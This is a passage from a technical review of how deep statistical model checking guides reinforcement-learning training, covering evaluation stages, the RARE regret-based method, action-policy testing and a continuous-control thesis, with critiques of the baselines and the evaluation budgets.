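This could be a misprint, or the analysis may have used the wrong bound. In this experiment the effect would be small. The stopping rule, EBStop, allows for an error of roughly

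s · √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) + 3R · ln(3/δ)/n,

where s is the standard deviation, R is the range of possible returns, n is the number of runs, and δ is the error probability allowed at that check. After the reported 23,000 runs, using 250 instead of 350 for R changes the result by only a fraction of a point, while the permitted error was about 5 points. Hoeffding's method would have suffered more, because the number of runs it requires grows with R². It would have stopped after about half as many runs as it needed.

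### Evaluation stages

Once engineers know where a network is weak, they can train it more in those places. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) automated this in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, extending a method the Saarland group first presented in 2021. They wanted to improve the weak regions that an average return hides, and to make training take account of the goal probability. This probability is hard to use directly as a reward because, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, a network that has never reached the goal learns nothing from its drives.

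Their solution keeps the usual rewards for learning but uses DSMC to decide where the network should practise:

1. The network trains normally for 10,000 episodes.
2. Training pauses while the program takes one starting state from each region and estimates the network's goal probability there. On Racetrack, each free cell is a region, and the car starts at rest.
3. The program gives each region a weight of 1 − E + 0.2, where E is the estimate.
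4. Training continues for another 10,000 episodes using these weights, and the program goes back to step 2.

There were ten such stages on Racetrack and three on MiniGrid, a set of grid-navigation tasks. The program can also evaluate the expected return, rescaled so that the worst possible value is 0 and the best is 1.

The weights can influence training in two ways. The first, evaluation-based initial distribution (EID), starts more drives in weak regions. Suppose three equally common regions have goal probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. Their weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, so they receive 10%, 30% and 60% of the new drives. Without the added 0.2, the first region would get no drives, and the network might get worse at driving there.

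The second variant, evaluation-based prioritized replay (EPR), changes which past moves the network learns from, without changing the starting positions. Deep Q-learning stores past moves in a memory and learns from a random selection of them. EPR selects moves more often if they come from drives that began in a weak region. This applies to every move in the drive, including those through later bends that the network already takes well. EPR needs a reinforcement learning algorithm that has such a memory, while EID works with any.

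### Results on Racetrack and MiniGrid

Gros and colleagues tested the method on Barto-big and River at 50% noise and on Maze at 10%. Maze and River have dead ends, where a car must first drive away from the goal. In the MiniGrid task, the network had to cross a grid with six randomly moving obstacles.

The researchers added evaluation stages to deep Q-learning, dueling deep Q-learning (which uses a different network structure), and an actor-critic method (which trains one network to act and another to judge its actions). They compared each with the same algorithm without evaluation stages. They also compared deep Q-learning with evaluation stages to prioritized replay, which trains again on the moves where the network's prediction was furthest off.

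When the stages evaluated the return, the improved deep Q-networks had less variance in return between cells on most of the Racetrack maps. The reduction was as much as about 40% and was clearest on Maze. The average return also rose slightly, which matters because a network that failed everywhere would have no variance either.

The next table shows how goal probability changed when the stages evaluated that instead. The hard regions are places the team had marked as difficult, such as the dead ends.

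| Task | Learning algorithm | Whole map | Hard regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-big | Deep Q-learning | No improvement | Not measured |
| Maze and River | Deep Q-learning | Higher | Higher, mostly by a larger amount |
| Maze | Dueling | About the same | Clearly higher |
| Barto-big | Actor-critic, EID only | Higher | Not measured |
| River | Actor-critic, EID only | About the same | Not measured |
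| MiniGrid | Deep Q-learning | Higher | Higher, by a larger amount |
| MiniGrid | Dueling | Higher with EPR, slightly lower with EID | Higher, especially with EPR |

As intended, the method helps most in difficult places, and it has little effect on Barto-big, which has a simpler layout. It cannot make up for an algorithm that hardly learns the task. Even with evaluation stages, the actor-critic networks failed when started from most parts of Maze, and they still performed much worse than the deep Q-networks on the other maps.

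*DSMC Evaluation Stages* gives most of these results as bar charts without numerical values, and each shows the best of several training runs. The paper's error bound of 0.01 for the final goal probabilities covers only the measurement of a finished network, not luck in training, and a comparison of best runs can depend on one lucky run. The group's 2021 experiments, which averaged over training runs, also found higher goal probabilities on Maze and River but not on Barto-big. That makes luck a less likely explanation for the improvement in deep Q-learning.

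The method has two other weaknesses. It needs starting states spread over the whole map, so it does not help when every drive begins in the same place. It also cannot distinguish cells where the policy drives badly from cells where even the best policy often fails.

### Restored states and estimated regret

A later method, RARE, addresses both weaknesses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces it for tasks with few starting states. During training, the program archives some of the states the car visits. Later drives can begin from these saved positions and velocities.

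The program saves to an archive states that seem useful for learning, such as unfamiliar states and states whose estimated value differs sharply from that of the next state. A sharp difference suggests that at least one of the network's two estimates is wrong. The program then thins out the archive so that the remaining states differ from one another, which left 151 on Maze. DSMC evaluates each of them along with the original starting states.

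RARE uses regret to choose where to train. Regret is the difference between the best achievable value in a state and the network's current value there. The next table shows why this matters, using two invented cells.

| Cell | Network's goal probability | Best possible | Weight in evaluation stages | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow alley | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wide bend | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

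Evaluation stages would give the alley more training, although the network cannot improve there. Regret directs the training to the bend.

Since the best achievable value is usually unknown, RARE replaces it with the highest estimate from earlier evaluations of nearby states. If no such estimates exist, it assumes a value of 1, which gives new areas high priority. As in evaluation stages, one variant changes where drives start and the other changes which moves the program replays. Both also balance the archive against the original starting states so that the network does not get worse at the actual task.

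The estimated regret can be too low or too high. Suppose the best possible goal probability in a region is 0.9, but no network has achieved more than 0.3. If the current network also achieves 0.3, its estimated regret is 0, and RARE does little training there, where it could help most. In the alley, a lucky estimate of 0.65 would leave an apparent regret of 0.05 that no training could remove. The largest Racetrack map in the study has at most 299,008 states, so a model checker could compute the true regret and show how often such errors occur. Gros and colleagues don't report this comparison.

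### How well RARE worked

Gros and colleagues compared RARE with deep Q-learning, with and without prioritized replay, and with Go-Explore. Go-Explore also restarts from saved states, but prefers those it has seldom visited, regardless of how well the network drives there. On an example map with two starting cells in one corner, the networks reached the goal with these probabilities:

| Method | Goal probability |
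|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 0.50 |
| Go-Explore | 0.65 |
| RARE | 0.74 |

The full experiments used 50% noise on River and 25% on Maze and a larger map, Hansen-bigger. All results are for drives from the start line. On Maze and Hansen-bigger, both RARE variants had higher returns and goal probabilities than all the baselines. On River, their returns were about the same as deep Q-learning's.

The advantage was clearest on a MiniGrid task where the network had to get past moving obstacles and open a door. Neither version of deep Q-learning ever found the goal. Go-Explore did, but RARE performed clearly better.

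These results are averages over several training runs, excluding those in which the network never reached the goal. If a method succeeded in two runs out of ten, its average would describe only those two, so the charts don't show how reliably each method produced a successful network.

The study also lacks a baseline of ordinary deep Q-learning with random starts, which would have been easy to include on Racetrack. Its deep Q-networks started every training drive on the start line, which had already proved much slower than random-start training on Ring. Part of RARE's lead over them may therefore come from starting drives in many places. Go-Explore does this too, so the comparison with it is better evidence for using DSMC estimates.

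A separate experiment tested the effect of regret by removing it from RARE, so that the program used only the network's current performance. The test map, an extended version of Maze, had narrow passages at the bottom from which even the best policy often fails. Without regret, training concentrated too much on these passages, and the starting-state variant achieved clearly lower returns and goal probabilities than it did with regret. Gros and colleagues had designed the map to show this effect, so the improvement on an ordinary map could be much smaller.

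### Finding avoidable failures by testing

Another way to find failures worth training on is to look for states where the network does worse than it does in a harder state. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, generated pairs of states in which any solution for the harder state also works for the easier one. For example, the easier state might be the same road with one car removed. If a network does worse on the emptier road, it must be driving badly there, because the driving that worked on the fuller road would have worked there too. This comparison can reveal a failure without knowledge of the optimum.

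Since chance affects each run, the researchers ran the network several times from both states and recorded a fault only if the easier state gave the lower return in every paired run. They then started up to half of the training runs from faulty states. They reduced this share when returns fluctuated strongly, because too much practice on faults could harm performance on the original task.

The number of faults clearly fell in a lunar landing game and a highway driving task, and fell slightly in two grid tasks. The results were mixed for a crossroads task and a walking robot. The method also produced high-return networks slightly less often than standard training. Unlike RARE, it needs someone to define what makes one state easier than another.

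### RARE in continuous tasks

Racetrack and MiniGrid have whole-number positions and a handful of actions. In a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) applied RARE to simulated robots that move and steer continuously. In one task, the robot earns rewards for driving fast along a circle, but in the harder versions parts of the circle lie behind walls. In the other, it must reach a series of targets while avoiding obstacles. A crash ends the run.

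On the circle task, with five training runs per method, RARE often raised the average probability of avoiding a crash or made it vary less between runs. The improvement depended on the robot and the difficulty, and was clearest with the task's original rewards. Results on the target task were more tentative because there was time for only one training run per method.

Restoring a state was harder than on Racetrack, where a few numbers fully describe the car. Scherer had to change the simulator's code to save and restore the robot's motion and the positions of all the objects. The archive sorted states only by the robot's position. In the target task, the obstacles move to new places in each run, so two states at the same position can present quite different problems. An earlier result from one may be of little use in predicting what the robot could achieve in the other.

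Scherer also chose the final networks by their training reward, a practice that the PyDSMC experiments give reason to avoid. Some of the measured differences may therefore reflect which saved network happened to have the highest training reward. Measuring several saved networks from each training run would reduce this problem.

### Whether the baselines had an equal budget

Gros and colleagues trained agents with evaluation stages and baseline agents for the same number of episodes, 110,000 on Racetrack. The setting listed in the RARE study was 100,000. These totals exclude the drives simulated for evaluation, which can far outnumber the training drives.

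Both studies allowed an error of 0.05 when they evaluated goal probabilities during training. Under the adaptive stopping rule, this takes about 95 to 740 runs per state, depending on the result. Maze has about 600 free cells, so one evaluation stage needs roughly 57,000 to 440,000 runs, while training uses 10,000 runs between stages. RARE evaluates only the 151 states in its archive, which reduces the total to between 14,000 and 111,000 runs, still more than the training uses.

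An evaluation drive takes less computation than a training drive because the network does not update its weights, and many evaluation drives can run in parallel. Neither study reports how long the evaluations took, so it is unclear whether the baselines would have caught up if given the same total computing time. Extra training might not have helped a network that had already stopped improving, however.

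A fairer test would give every method the same total time and let the baselines use DSMC, but only to select their best saved network. Any remaining advantage would then come from retraining in weak regions rather than from more computation or better selection.

The evaluations could probably also need far fewer runs, since allowing an error of 0.1 instead of 0.05 reduces the maximum to 185 per state. In evaluation stages, this error shifts a region's weight by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0.2 to 1.2. That should be accurate enough to decide where to train next, and the engineers can save the precise estimates for the finished network.
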